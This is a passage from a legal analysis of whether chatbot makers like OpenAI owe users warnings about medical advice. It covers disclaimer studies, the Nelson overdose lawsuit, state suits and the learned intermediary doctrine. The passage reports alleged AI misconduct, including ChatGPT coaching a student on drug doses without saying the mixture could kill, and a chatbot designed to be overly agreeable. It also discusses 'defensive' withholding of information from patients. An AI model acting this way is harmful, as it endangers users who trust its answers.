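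The hindsight argument is stronger. A lawyer can use the chat logs to find the exact message that lacked a warning and then write the missing sentence, but OpenAI could not have read the conversation in advance. A fair version of Twerski and Henderson's test would require a plaintiff to propose a rule the company could have applied beforehand, such as "when someone who has taken a sedative asks about adding another, explain that the mixture can stop their breathing". The plaintiff would also have to consider how often the rule would misfire. Winters's lawyers ask for a prominent disclosure of how inaccurate medical answers can be, which is easy to apply but does not mention clots.

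### The label that a chatbot can make mistakes

The label on Winters's screen read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." It does well on timing, since it was there whenever he read an answer, but badly on most of the other criteria. It warns of mistakes without stating that one could lead to injury, or how severe the injury could be. Checking is a way to avoid harm, but the label doesn't explain how to check whether a tender groin is dangerous, or how quickly to do so.

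Whether the notice was prominent enough is more debatable. Users can easily stop paying attention to a small notice that never changes, but OpenAI can reply that nobody could use ChatGPT for a year without seeing it. Even if Winters saw and understood the notice, it told him only what he would have known from using the chatbot.

The label still fully covers the danger when a user asks about a film's release date, but the same seven words also have to cover the danger of a blood clot. Ortho's warning in *MacDonald* was more specific, since it at least mentioned clotting and death.

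### Cautions inside the answers

A caution in the answer itself is harder to miss than a label at the edge of the screen, and it can be tailored to the question. In the best-known study of how often chatbots include such cautions, researchers found a steep decline.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they put each question three times to models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to consult a doctor did not count.

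| Year of the models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers. The researchers also tested models that can read images on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The average disclaimer rate for these images fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. Models that diagnosed the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers.

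Disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety. This pattern is more troubling than the average rate, because one would expect disclaimers meant to prevent injury to be more common in answers about emergencies and drug safety.

The trend is less certain than the table suggests. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and a single Google model with a rate of 57.2% raised the 2024 average considerably. Sharma and colleagues also used the models through their programming interfaces, so they could not count the label displayed on ChatGPT's website. They asked each question separately, so their results don't show whether disclaimers become less common during a long conversation, as Winters alleges. But when they showed mammograms to successive 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the disclaimer rate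 fell from 11.7% in the May version to zero in the November version. The answers Winters received changed between October 2024 and February 2025, so a model update, rather than the length of the conversation, may explain the change. That might be worse for OpenAI before a jury, because the company would have chosen to release the update.

The results also depend on what counts as a disclaimer. ChatGPT's October 2024 referral of Winters to a healthcare provider would have scored zero in this study. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) counted both referrals and statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. It collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to 19 mental health cases, each written as a clinician, a relative or the patient might write it. Only 11% of the answers said that the model was not qualified, but 85% recommended seeing a professional,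 as did 95% of the answers to patients and relatives. GPT-5.6 Sol referred every patient and relative to a professional and never said that it was not a doctor.

The 85% is approximate because a model did the counting, and in a sample that human coders also checked, they found the recommendation less often than the model did. The cases also covered only mental health. Still, the two studies together suggest that developers have largely dropped "I am not a doctor" but kept "See a doctor." That may be an improvement, because the recommendation tells users what to do, while the disclaimer leaves them to work it out.

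But users cannot tell which problem is urgent from advice that appears in 95% of answers. Someone who has seen it after questions about poor sleep and mild stress has little reason to act differently when it appears after a question about chest pain. The recommendation meets the third requirement, on avoiding harm, only if it includes how soon to go and what could happen otherwise. Neither study measured whether answers included this information, so neither can show how many contained an adequate warning.

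### The Nelson suit

The clearest test of a specific warning is the suit over the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on May 12, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), their claims include failure to warn, defective design and wrongful death.

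Nelson had used ChatGPT for homework and computer problems before he began asking it about drugs. It refused at first, but the complaint alleges that after a 2024 update it started to coach him, suggesting drugs and doses. In the early hours of May 31, 2025, he had been drinking and had taken a large dose of kratom, a plant-based drug that acts on the same receptors as opioids. He felt sick and asked whether Xanax, an anti-anxiety medicine, would help.

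In *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student*, Dupré reports that ChatGPT noted the combination could be risky but, according to the complaint, never told the student it could kill him. It gave doses, suggested he could add the allergy medicine Benadryl, and advised him to go to a dark, quiet room. Gizmodo adds that the chatbot told him Xanax could "smooth out" his high. His mother found him dead the next day. A toxicology report concluded that alcohol, Xanax and kratom had probably stopped his breathing.

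Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, told the press that ChatGPT recommended the drugs "without offering even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". This complaint is much narrower than Winters's objection to the label. It specifies the alternative warning that Twerski and Henderson would require, which fits in one sentence.

The label on Xanax offers a model for such a warning. Since 2016, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required Xanax and similar medicines to carry a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, that taking them with opioids can cause severe sedation, failure to breathe, coma and death. The boxed warning does not mention kratom, but the danger is closely related. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT's caution was weaker than the label's, because "risky" could mean something as minor as a bad headache. OpenAI will struggle to argue that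 the danger was unknown or that nobody had worked out how to describe it.

The dosing advice is a separate fault. Wyeth warned of a danger but failed to rule out the risky method, while ChatGPT allegedly warned of a danger and then gave instructions for the risky method, which implies that the risk was manageable at those doses. This resembles overpromotion, except that Parke-Davis's advertisements and its warning reached doctors separately, while ChatGPT's warning and the advice that contradicted it were in the same conversation. A more severe warning at the top might not have fixed this if the plan below it had stayed the same, since a frightened reader could take the plan as the way to stay safe.

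In OpenAI's favor, ChatGPT did mention a danger, and a maker has no duty to warn of an obvious one. Many people know that mixing drugs can kill. But Nelson asked about a specific mixture, which suggests that the answer was not obvious to him. According to the complaint, as reported in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), he told his mother that ChatGPT had access to everything on the internet and so "had to be right". OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, but this is a no-reliance statement that leaves out the danger. It adds that the version Nelson used is no longer available, which matters to future users.

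Press accounts of the complaint differ on an important detail. CBS News reports an allegation that ChatGPT called the combination safe, which is hard to reconcile with the caution that Dupré and Gizmodo describe. Jurors would need to read the messages in order. If ChatGPT said both things, the contradiction would be even stronger.

A chatbot is unlikely to give a specific warning about a danger it has not detected. ChatGPT recognised some danger in Nelson's question, so it could have stated the danger properly, but with Winters it allegedly missed the clot altogether. For cases like his, a company would need a warning that does not depend on a correct diagnosis. For example, the chatbot could list the signs of a clot whenever someone who has barely moved for days mentions pain in a leg or the groin. Many people who saw this warning would have only a pulled muscle, but most of them would lose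 little by reading it.

### Advertising and the October 2026 state suits

OpenAI's public statements could weaken its warnings, as Parke-Davis's did. Florida sued the company on June 1, 2026, and the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes one advertising campaign that showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and others that showed it fixing cars and writing self-care plans. Florida alleges that OpenAI's social media posts encouraged people to trust ChatGPT with managing their healthcare, and that the advertisements did not disclose that it can be wrong. The complaint also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

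The posts on healthcare would matter most in an injury case. A farming advertisement has little to do with blood clots, and OpenAI can dismiss Altman's remark about experts as ordinary sales talk. Altman made that remark in August 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which encourages users to upload their medical records, in January 2026. Both came after Nelson's death and Winters's embolism, but later plaintiffs can use them.

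The eight states that sued on October 14, 2026, make a similar argument about safety. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as putting safety first while designing it to agree too readily and feign compassion, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). In a statement quoted in Carolino's *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (2026), Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, contrasted the company's safety claims with "dangerous medical advice."

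The plaintiffs mention warnings mainly to allege that they were missing. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks adequately and want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson replied by listing protections such as parental controls and break reminders. These address the states' concern for children but would not have warned an adult like Winters.

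These are consumer protection cases, so the question is whether OpenAI misled the public rather than whether a warning would have prevented a particular injury. A state could win by proving that the company overstated ChatGPT's safety, even if every medical answer carried a caution. An injured user would still have to connect the advertising to their decision, although *Stevens* allows a jury to infer that connection. The allegations also have less independent support than the number of suits suggests. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages.

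### Disclosures that statutes require

In drug cases, making every disclosure the law requires is usually not enough to avoid liability. Wyeth used a label that the FDA had approved, but it remained responsible for the contents and could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. The court in *Stevens* reached a similar conclusion under California law. More generally, under section 4 of the Third Restatement, compliance with a safety statute or regulation counts in the maker's favour, but a jury can still find the product defective.

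Legislators can require courts to presume that an approved warning is adequate, as Texas does for FDA-approved drug warnings, with some exceptions. But the FDA examines the evidence on a particular drug before it approves the label. The new chatbot laws mostly require a standard notice that the user is talking to a machine, and nobody checks whether that notice covers the dangers of a given answer.

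California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that can meet a user's social needs. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. The statute expressly adds these duties to those under other laws, so an operator that complies can still face a claim for failure to warn. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours during it. Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

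Neither notice would have helped Winters or Nelson much. Neither complaint suggests that they mistook ChatGPT for a person. Nelson seems to have trusted it partly because it was a machine that had read everything.

Utah's HB 452, a 2025 law on mental health chatbots, comes closest to rewarding a company for what it discloses. It requires suppliers to tell users that the chatbot is not human, but this notice alone does not qualify them for the defence the law offers. To qualify, a supplier must write a policy, file it with the state and follow it. The policy must describe the chatbot's purpose and limits, and provide for involving licensed therapists in development, testing the chatbot regularly and responding when a user is at acute risk. The defence appears to cover accusations of breaking Utah's professional licensing rules rather than ordinary injury claims.

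## Warnings given to a doctor or other intermediary

Parke-Davis addressed its warnings about Chloromycetin to doctors, and the court in *Stevens* did not object to that. Under the learned intermediary rule, a company that makes a prescription drug or medical device usually meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor. It doesn't have to warn the patient as well, even if the doctor ignores the warning or never passes it on.

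Chatbot companies have reason to want similar treatment. Their chatbots often tell users to see a doctor, some doctors use chatbots at work, and other businesses build their own chatbots on a developer's model. In each situation the company can point to someone else who might have prevented the injury. Whether that should protect the company depends on why the law lets a drug maker rely on a doctor.

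### The rule and its premises

The rule got its name in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), an Eighth Circuit decision. Go Syfert's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish*, which collects later citations, includes a 2004 ruling from Maine that credits the case with first describing the rule. Cornish's eyesight had deteriorated after she took chloroquine, the same drug as in *Yarrow*. The court called her doctor a "learned intermediary" between her and the manufacturer. It reasoned that a doctor who knew about the side effect and its symptoms would have had an excellent chance of preventing the injury. The rule now protects drug makers, but it began as a reason to hold Sterling liable for not properly warning doctors.

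Under section 6(d) of the Third Restatement, a maker must give reasonable warnings to prescribers and other health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". It must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that those providers will not be in that position. Rybicki and Sacks (2025), who write for defence lawyers, describe the rule as an exception to the general duty to warn consumers. A company relying on the exception therefore has to show that the reasons for it apply.

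Courts have given five main reasons, although few opinions list them all:

1. The doctor knows the patient's history, other medicines and particular weaknesses.
2. The doctor has the training to understand a technical warning.
3. The doctor chooses the treatment.
4. The doctor controls access, because the patient cannot lawfully get the drug without a prescription.
5. The maker has no easy way to reach the patient.

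FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* quotes a 1988 New Jersey ruling that combines the first two, holding that the doctor is best placed to match the drug's properties to the "susceptibilities of the patient". Bexis (2026), the pen name of a defence lawyer, stresses the doctor-patient relationship and quotes a Delaware decision that patients expect a doctor's "informed independent judgment". On this view, a maker's direct warnings could harm patients by frightening them away from a drug they need.

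A warning to a doctor is useful because the doctor has the knowledge to understand it, and the patient benefits from that knowledge because they need the doctor's prescription to get the drug. An expert can't protect people who can get a product without the expert's approval.

### Vaccines, contraceptives and advertising

The government had licensed the polio vaccine in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, which carried a one-in-a-million risk of causing polio, only as a prescription drug. But Glynn Davis received it at a mass vaccination clinic in Montana, where no doctor weighed his individual risks. At his age, he had about the same small chance of catching polio without the vaccine as from it, so the choice was not obvious. The Ninth Circuit held that Wyeth had to make sure a warning reached the people at the clinic. It suggested posters, advertisements, spoken warnings or forms for people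 to read and sign, any of which Wyeth could have required the organisers to use.

In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), eight-month-old Anita Reyes contracted polio after a nurse at a Texas county clinic gave her the vaccine. The nurse had read Wyeth's warning, but nurses at the clinic did not usually pass it on. Anita's mother had signed a form that released the state from liability but contained no warning. The Fifth Circuit upheld the award against Wyeth. The company had warned the nurse, but she was not weighing the risk for the individual child. Some later courts have accepted nurses who give vaccines as learned intermediaries, according to citations collected by Go Syfert, which suggests that a professional's title matters less than what they do.

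In *MacDonald*, the birth control case, Massachusetts's highest court required Ortho to warn the patient herself, even though a doctor had prescribed the pill. The court reasoned that healthy women often choose the pill on their own initiative and may take it for a year between appointments, and that Ortho could easily reach them. An older New York opinion on vLex describes oral contraceptives as the exception among prescription drugs, because federal rules put the warnings in the package instead of leaving them to the medical community.

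The New Jersey Supreme Court went further in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999). Wyeth had advertised Norplant, a contraceptive implanted under the skin of the arm, on television and in women's magazines. Women who used it complained of side effects and of pain and scarring when doctors removed it. The court held that a company that advertises a drug directly to patients must also warn them directly. Wyeth's advertising showed that the company could reach women and that they had a part in choosing Norplant. But the court presumed that a company had met this duty if its advertising complied with FDA rules.

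*MacDonald* and *Perez* are harder to defend than the vaccine cases, because a doctor still examined each woman and could have refused the prescription. The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* also objects that New Jersey's legislature had put the learned intermediary rule into a statute before the court decided *Perez*.

### Courts that kept the rule

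Other states have been reluctant to follow New Jersey. In *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), Patricia Hamilton developed a lupus-like syndrome after taking Remicade for Crohn's disease. A clinic had shown her a video from the manufacturer, Centocor, that did not mention the syndrome, though the package insert for doctors did (Midpage, *Centocor, Inc. v. Hamilton*). A Texas appeals court created an exception for advertising to patients, but the state Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. The court held that a drug maker that adequately warns prescribers has no further duty to warn patients (Meece, Phillips and Shoebotham, 2012, *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Direct-to-Consumer Exception to Learned-Intermediary Doctrine*).

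*Centocor* was a poor test of whether advertising should create an exception to the learned intermediary doctrine. The Texas Lawbook reports that Hamilton's husband first heard of the drug in a news report, and that she decided to take it after seeing her doctor but before watching the video. The video therefore could not have persuaded her to ask for it. Mondaq's *Direct-To-Consumer Advertising And The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2012) quotes the court as accepting that future claims might call for an exception.

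In *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly* (2022), a man who had a stroke after taking Cialis sued its maker, and a federal court asked the Washington Supreme Court whether the state had an exception to the rule for drugs advertised to consumers. The court said it did not, because the policies behind the rule "remain intact" even for those drugs. A patient persuaded by an advertisement still needs a doctor to prescribe the drug. Yeary (2022), a defence lawyer, pointed out that no other state had adopted New Jersey's exception in 23 years.

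West Virginia briefly rejected the whole rule. Pfotenhauer's *State v. Karl* recounts that Nancy Gellner died three days after her doctor prescribed the heartburn drug Propulsid. In *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl*, the West Virginia Supreme Court (2007) held that drug makers had the same duty to warn consumers as any other manufacturer. The court relied heavily on the growth of drug advertising, although the Federalist Society notes that no advertising was at issue in the case.

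Justice Maynard (2007), concurring in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, imagined a patient who sues both a small-town doctor and the maker of a heavily advertised drug. He feared that the learned intermediary rule would release the maker and leave the doctor to defend the case alone. That can happen only if the maker adequately warned the doctor, so the outcome may be fair. Justice Albright (2007) dissented, calling the majority "exceptionally shortsighted" for deciding that the rule had outlived its purpose.

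In 2016 the legislature sided with the dissent and passed a statute that, as Bexis notes, overturned *Karl*. The statute requires a patient to prove that the maker unreasonably failed to warn health-care providers who could have reduced the risk.

In *Dearinger*, the court counted every state as having adopted the learned intermediary rule "in some iteration". That count is generous, because North Dakota's Supreme Court has never decided a case on the rule. According to Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All Part 3*, support there comes from federal judges' predictions of how that court would rule. But California, where Winters has sued, clearly accepts the rule. JD Supra reports that the state's Supreme Court reaffirmed it in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024).

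### Warning the hospital as well as the surgeon

A hospital is often the intermediary between the maker of a device and the surgeon who uses it. Fred Taylor suffered serious complications after a surgeon removed his prostate with the da Vinci robot, which Intuitive Surgical had sold to the hospital. It was the surgeon's first unsupervised prostate removal with the robot. According to Horty Springer's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017), the surgeon and the hospital settled, and a jury ruled for Intuitive.

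The Washington Supreme Court vacated that verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital. Justice Owens, writing for the majority in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017), reasoned that the hospital needed to know the robot's dangers because it had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. Heller's *Three Questions Raised by Decision Expanding Failure to Warn Manufacturer Liability* traces the duty to Washington's product liability statute, which requires makers to warn purchasers. The majority held that the learned intermediary rule, which excuses a maker from warning the patient, did not excuse Intuitive from warning the hospital.

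In dissent, Justice Barbara Madsen argued that Taylor could not recover for breach of a duty that Intuitive owed to someone else. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a pro-business group, added that the majority had not explained how a warning to the hospital could have helped him. It plausibly could have, because Intuitive had advised surgeons to begin with simple cases and avoid obese patients, and Taylor was obese. A hospital that knew of this advice could have required more supervised operations or given the surgeon an easier first patient.

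### The premises applied to chatbots

There may be an intermediary between a chatbot's maker and the person at risk in some settings but not in others. The table applies the five premises to four settings.

| Premise | Lay user alone | User told to see a doctor | Clinician using a medical chatbot | Business using a developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary knows the person at risk | There is no intermediary | Only if the user goes | Usually | Sometimes |
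| Intermediary understands the risk | No | Understands the illness, but may not know what the chatbot advised | Understands the medicine, but often not how the model fails | Depends partly on what the developer discloses |
| Intermediary makes the choice | No, the user does | Only if the user waits | Yes, with the patient's consent | Chooses the design, but users decide whether to follow an answer |
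| Intermediary controls access | No | No | Usually, for prescribed treatment | Yes, to its own chatbot |
| Maker cannot easily reach the person at risk | False | False | Usually true | Partly true |

### A lay user with no doctor

None of the premises holds when someone like Sam Nelson asks a chatbot about drugs. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, conclude that the basis for shielding the company "falls away" because no clinician stands between the company and the patient. The company then owes any duty to warn directly to the user, although Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled whether that duty will rest on strict liability, negligence or another theory.

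OpenAI's position is weaker than Wyeth's in *Davis*, because Wyeth needed the clinic's help to put up a poster, whereas OpenAI communicates with every user through its product. Even a court that rejects *Perez* could accept this distinction, since a patient who sees an advertisement for Cialis still needs a prescription to get the drug, while a user can get a dosing schedule from ChatGPT without going through a prescriber.

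A chatbot may also have information that no doctor has. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacy's records showed that Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin and similar painkillers, but the pharmacy still filled her prescription for a related drug. Courts usually let pharmacies leave warnings to the prescribing doctor. The Illinois Supreme Court held that this pharmacy had to warn either Happel or her doctor because it knew about both the allergy and the danger. A chatbot is in a similar position when a user has just told it what they have taken, and it can warn them in its next sentence.

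The user's own expertise could occasionally help the company. Under California's sophisticated user rule, makers don't have to warn trained professionals about dangers that their profession already knows. A pharmacist who took Xanax with an opioid on a chatbot's advice might therefore lose a failure-to-warn claim, but the rule would not apply to a student like Nelson.

### A user told to see a doctor

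If a chatbot answers a question about chest pain and adds "see a doctor", the company could argue that the doctor is now the intermediary, since a doctor can examine the user and correct any mistake. This is the most natural reading of OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT does not replace medical care.

The comparison with a drug maker fails because the chatbot company has not warned the doctor of anything. Sterling's duty was to tell doctors about a particular side effect and its symptoms. A chatbot that refers a user to a doctor sends no message to the clinic about what it advised or how often it misses a blood clot. The company also doesn't know whether the user has a doctor, can afford one or will get an appointment in time. A referral may be a useful instruction to the user, but it doesn't transfer the duty to warn.

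Doctors may also not know that a patient has used a chatbot. Etkin and Joralemon cite an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians in which 29% had never had a patient disclose using AI, while 30% believed that most of their patients used it. They propose that clinicians routinely ask, "have you used an AI chatbot for advice about your medications or symptoms?" Existing practice requires clinicians to ask what medicines patients take, but that question is less likely to reveal that a patient stopped a prescribed drug on a chatbot's advice, or came to the appointment already convinced of a diagnosis.

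If courts treated a doctor's failure to ask as malpractice, chatbot companies would have a better argument that doctors share the blame. But Etkin and Joralemon base the duty to ask on ordinary malpractice law, not on the learned intermediary rule. A doctor's failure to ask would not show that the company had warned anyone. A doctor also can't correct advice that the user follows before the next appointment.

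An emergency medical crew examined Winters on June 8, 2025, and could have sent him to hospital whatever ChatGPT had advised. But the crew left, and two days later ChatGPT was telling him how to get back to his chair. Unlike a doctor, who can stop prescribing a drug, the crew could not stop ChatGPT from answering his further questions.

If a user sees a doctor who makes an independent mistake, the company may have a causation defence, depending on whether the chatbot's advice still contributed to the harm. This defence is not available if the user never saw a doctor. The learned intermediary rule would give the company much broader protection, because it protects a drug maker that warned the doctor even if the doctor does nothing with the warning.

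Some chatbots already leave out medical information as though a doctor will supply it. Gringras, drawing on a preregistered study called IatroBench, argues that chatbots provide accurate medical information with suitable context when a physician is asking, and that they should do the same for patients. He calls the alternative "defensive AI", meaning safety measures that are intended to avoid liability but create it. He relies on section 323 of the Second Restatement, under which a person who undertakes to help someone can be liable for doing so carelessly. A company that gives lay users less information than it gives doctors, because it assumes those users will see a doctor, would have to explain why that assumption was reasonable.

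### A clinician using a medical chatbot

The rule fits much better when a doctor consults a chatbot and the patient never sees its answer. The doctor knows the patient, chooses the treatment and writes the prescription, while the company has no direct contact with the patient. Etkin and Joralemon accept that the rule may still protect the developer of software that works "behind the clinician", for instance by flagging drug interactions in an electronic health record.

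Developers' best argument for extending the rule this far comes from a recent ruling on infant formula, *Watson v. Mead Johnson* (2026). A jury awarded $60 million to the mother of a premature baby who died at 25 days old after receiving Mead Johnson's formula in intensive care, but the Illinois Appellate Court reversed the verdict. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Illinois Appellate Court Extends Learned Intermediary Doctrine* explains that, although formula is not a prescription drug, the court applied the learned intermediary rule because hospital staff gave it under a doctor's direction. Yeary (2026) believes this is the first appellate ruling on the point. She says the feeding decision was effectively a prescription because the doctors had reviewed the baby's weight, age and other conditions before making it.

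If the doctor's role matters more than the product's legal category, a chatbot can qualify without being a drug or a device. A developer could argue that it tells clinicians what its chatbot is for and where it tends to fail, and that a clinician checks each suggestion against the patient's records, accepts or rejects it, and takes professional responsibility for the decision. The developer could add that patients can do little with a warning about software they never use, and might refuse good treatment because of it, so direct liability for failing to warn them would not improve safety.

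Courts have applied similar reasoning to software without relying on the learned intermediary rule. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a clinic had licensed software for detecting heart disease. According to Black's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the licence left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, and the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those issues. The patient was not a party to the licence, so it could not waive his claim, but it gave the developer evidence that diagnosis was the clinic's job.

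The argument for extending the learned intermediary rule to chatbots is sound as long as the clinician can catch the mistake. A drug label lists a medicine's known side effects, so the doctor can look for them. A chatbot can make a different error in every answer and write it as fluently as the truth. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), an article on AI in clinical misdiagnosis, argues that the rule presumes doctors are better placed than the maker to judge the risk to a patient. It contends that when a model invents a convincing chain of evidence, a doctor working under normal conditions is less able than the developer to detect the failure.

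A court could apply the rule where a doctor can easily check a clinical chatbot's output and refuse it where checking is hard, even for the same chatbot. A doctor can quickly check an interaction warning that links to the drug's official label. A recommendation that condenses 300 pages of records into one paragraph is much harder to check, because the doctor would have to read the records to know what the chatbot had left out. Section 6(d) supports this approach because its test is whether providers can actually reduce the risk.

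Time pressure makes checking less likely. *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a brief in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to the brief, doctors face growing expectations to use AI to reduce errors, but the way health systems are adopting it could increase burnout and weaken error prevention. A developer that sells its chatbot as a way to see more patients per hour will struggle to prove it expected doctors to verify every answer. This resembles the overpromotion in *Stevens*, except that the sales pitch undermines the checking instead of the warning.

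Tschider (2025) argues in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* that the FDA's approach to AI devices may not meaningfully reduce injuries, yet courts may deny injured patients compensation because they defer to the FDA and assume that doctors have the necessary expertise. Some chatbots may not go through FDA review at all. Lanphear (2026) notes in *AI Enters the Exam Room* that software supporting a professional's decisions can fall outside the agency's device rules, while software that guides patients directly may be subject to them. The presence of a doctor could therefore relieve a developer of both regulatory review and liability to the patient for inadequate warnings. This is a good reason for courts to demand evidence that the doctor could protect the patient instead of assuming it.

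Part of that protection depends on the hospital. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, calls the learned intermediary rule a useful analogy that fits less well when proper oversight depends on things the clinician doesn't control. A hospital may choose the chatbot, connect it to patient records, and decide which staff can use it and how long they have to review its answers. Under the reasoning in *Taylor*, the chatbot's developer should warn the hospital too. If tests show that the chatbot misses allergies recorded in scanned letters, telling the hospital is more useful than putting a note on the doctor's screen, because the hospital can have someone enter the allergies in a form the chatbot reads.

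The developer has a weaker defence when a doctor uses an ordinary chatbot on a personal phone. Even under the traditional rule, the developer must have adequately warned the doctor, and any doctor already knows more than the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" conveys.

### A business that builds on a developer's model

Suppose a start-up builds a symptom checker on OpenAI's model and leaves out any advice about emergencies. If a user dies of a heart attack, OpenAI will say that it relied on the start-up to warn users. The start-up is not a doctor, so the learned intermediary rule does not fit. California has a separate rule for suppliers whose products reach people through another business.

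The California Supreme Court considered a supplier's duty to warn in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). William Webb, a warehouseman and driver, handled asbestos cement pipe made by Johns-Manville between 1969 and 1979 and developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, and traces of it ended up in the pipe. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville and 18% to Special Electric. The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, which argued that it did not need to warn such an expert buyer.

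The Supreme Court restored the verdict. It adopted the sophisticated intermediary rule, under which a supplier can meet its duty to warn the eventual users if it proves two things:

1. It adequately warned the business it sold to, or knew that the business was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually and reasonably relied on that business to pass on appropriate warnings.

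The second requirement makes this rule stricter than the one for doctors. A supplier such as Special Electric has to prove that it actually relied on the buyer to warn users and had good reason to, while a drug maker does not have to prove in each case that it was reasonable to trust the prescriber. The court considers how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could effectively warn users itself.

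Special Electric met neither requirement. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but there was no evidence that it knew of crocidolite's particular danger, and one of Special Electric's salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

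The court described *Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990) as an example of how California judges had already applied the principle behind the rule. In that case, a skier's bindings did not release during a fall, and the maker of the bindings won. It had told the rental shop that the bindings did not work with certain untreated boots, and had explained how to recognise and treat those boots. The maker had no effective way to warn each skier, and the shop had its own legal duty to do so.

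OpenAI would want its dealings with the start-up to resemble those in *Persons*. It could tell the start-up which emergencies the model tends to miss, supply wording for a warning and require the start-up to display it. A general statement that models make errors would not be enough, just as knowing about asbestos in general did not make Johns-Manville aware of crocidolite. The start-up might know that chatbots invent facts without knowing that this model becomes more reassuring as a conversation continues.

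Contract terms can be evidence of reliance. OpenAI's usage policies forbid tailored medical advice without a licensed professional, so it could argue that it expected the start-up to involve one. But under *Webb*, a supplier cannot ignore known facts that suggest a substantial risk that the warning won't reach users. If OpenAI knows that the start-up advertises its symptom checker as a way to avoid seeing a doctor, the policy is better evidence that OpenAI recognised the danger than that it reasonably relied on the start-up. The court also noted that a business may withhold a warning that would make its product less attractive, and a start-up that sells quick reassurance has that incentive.

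A model differs from asbestos mainly in how easily the supplier can reach the user. Special Electric could not print a label on every length of pipe. A developer's model writes the answers that users see, so the developer could train it to include an emergency warning in any product that uses it. This would not always work, because the start-up might filter out the warning or use the model only to sort symptoms, without showing users its output. But a developer that could have put the warning in the answer has less reason to rely on someone else to add it.

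Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye agreed that Special Electric should pay but objected to part of the new rule. She saw no reason to excuse a supplier that fails to warn its buyer when it knows only that the buyer should be aware of the danger, since warning a direct customer takes so little effort. She also suggested that advances in information technology might help suppliers find and warn the people at risk. Both points are stronger for a developer that can message every business customer when it discovers a fault.

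A developer may have a separate defence under the component parts rule, which *Webb* also describes. The supplier of a component is generally not liable for injuries from the finished product unless the component was defective, or the supplier took part in integrating it and that integration made the product defective. This rule would favour OpenAI if the start-up took a sound general-purpose model and gave it the wrong dosing table. It would not help if the model itself tended to attribute the signs of a heart attack to harmless causes, or if OpenAI's engineers had helped adapt it for medical use and caused the fault.

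## When a warning does not excuse an unsafe design

A user who received a clear warning can still argue that the company should have removed the danger. Winters makes this argument, saying that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation and sent him for medical help. OpenAI would prefer a rule that a product with an adequate warning is not defective. American courts once had good authority for such a rule, and some still apply it.

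### Two comments in conflict

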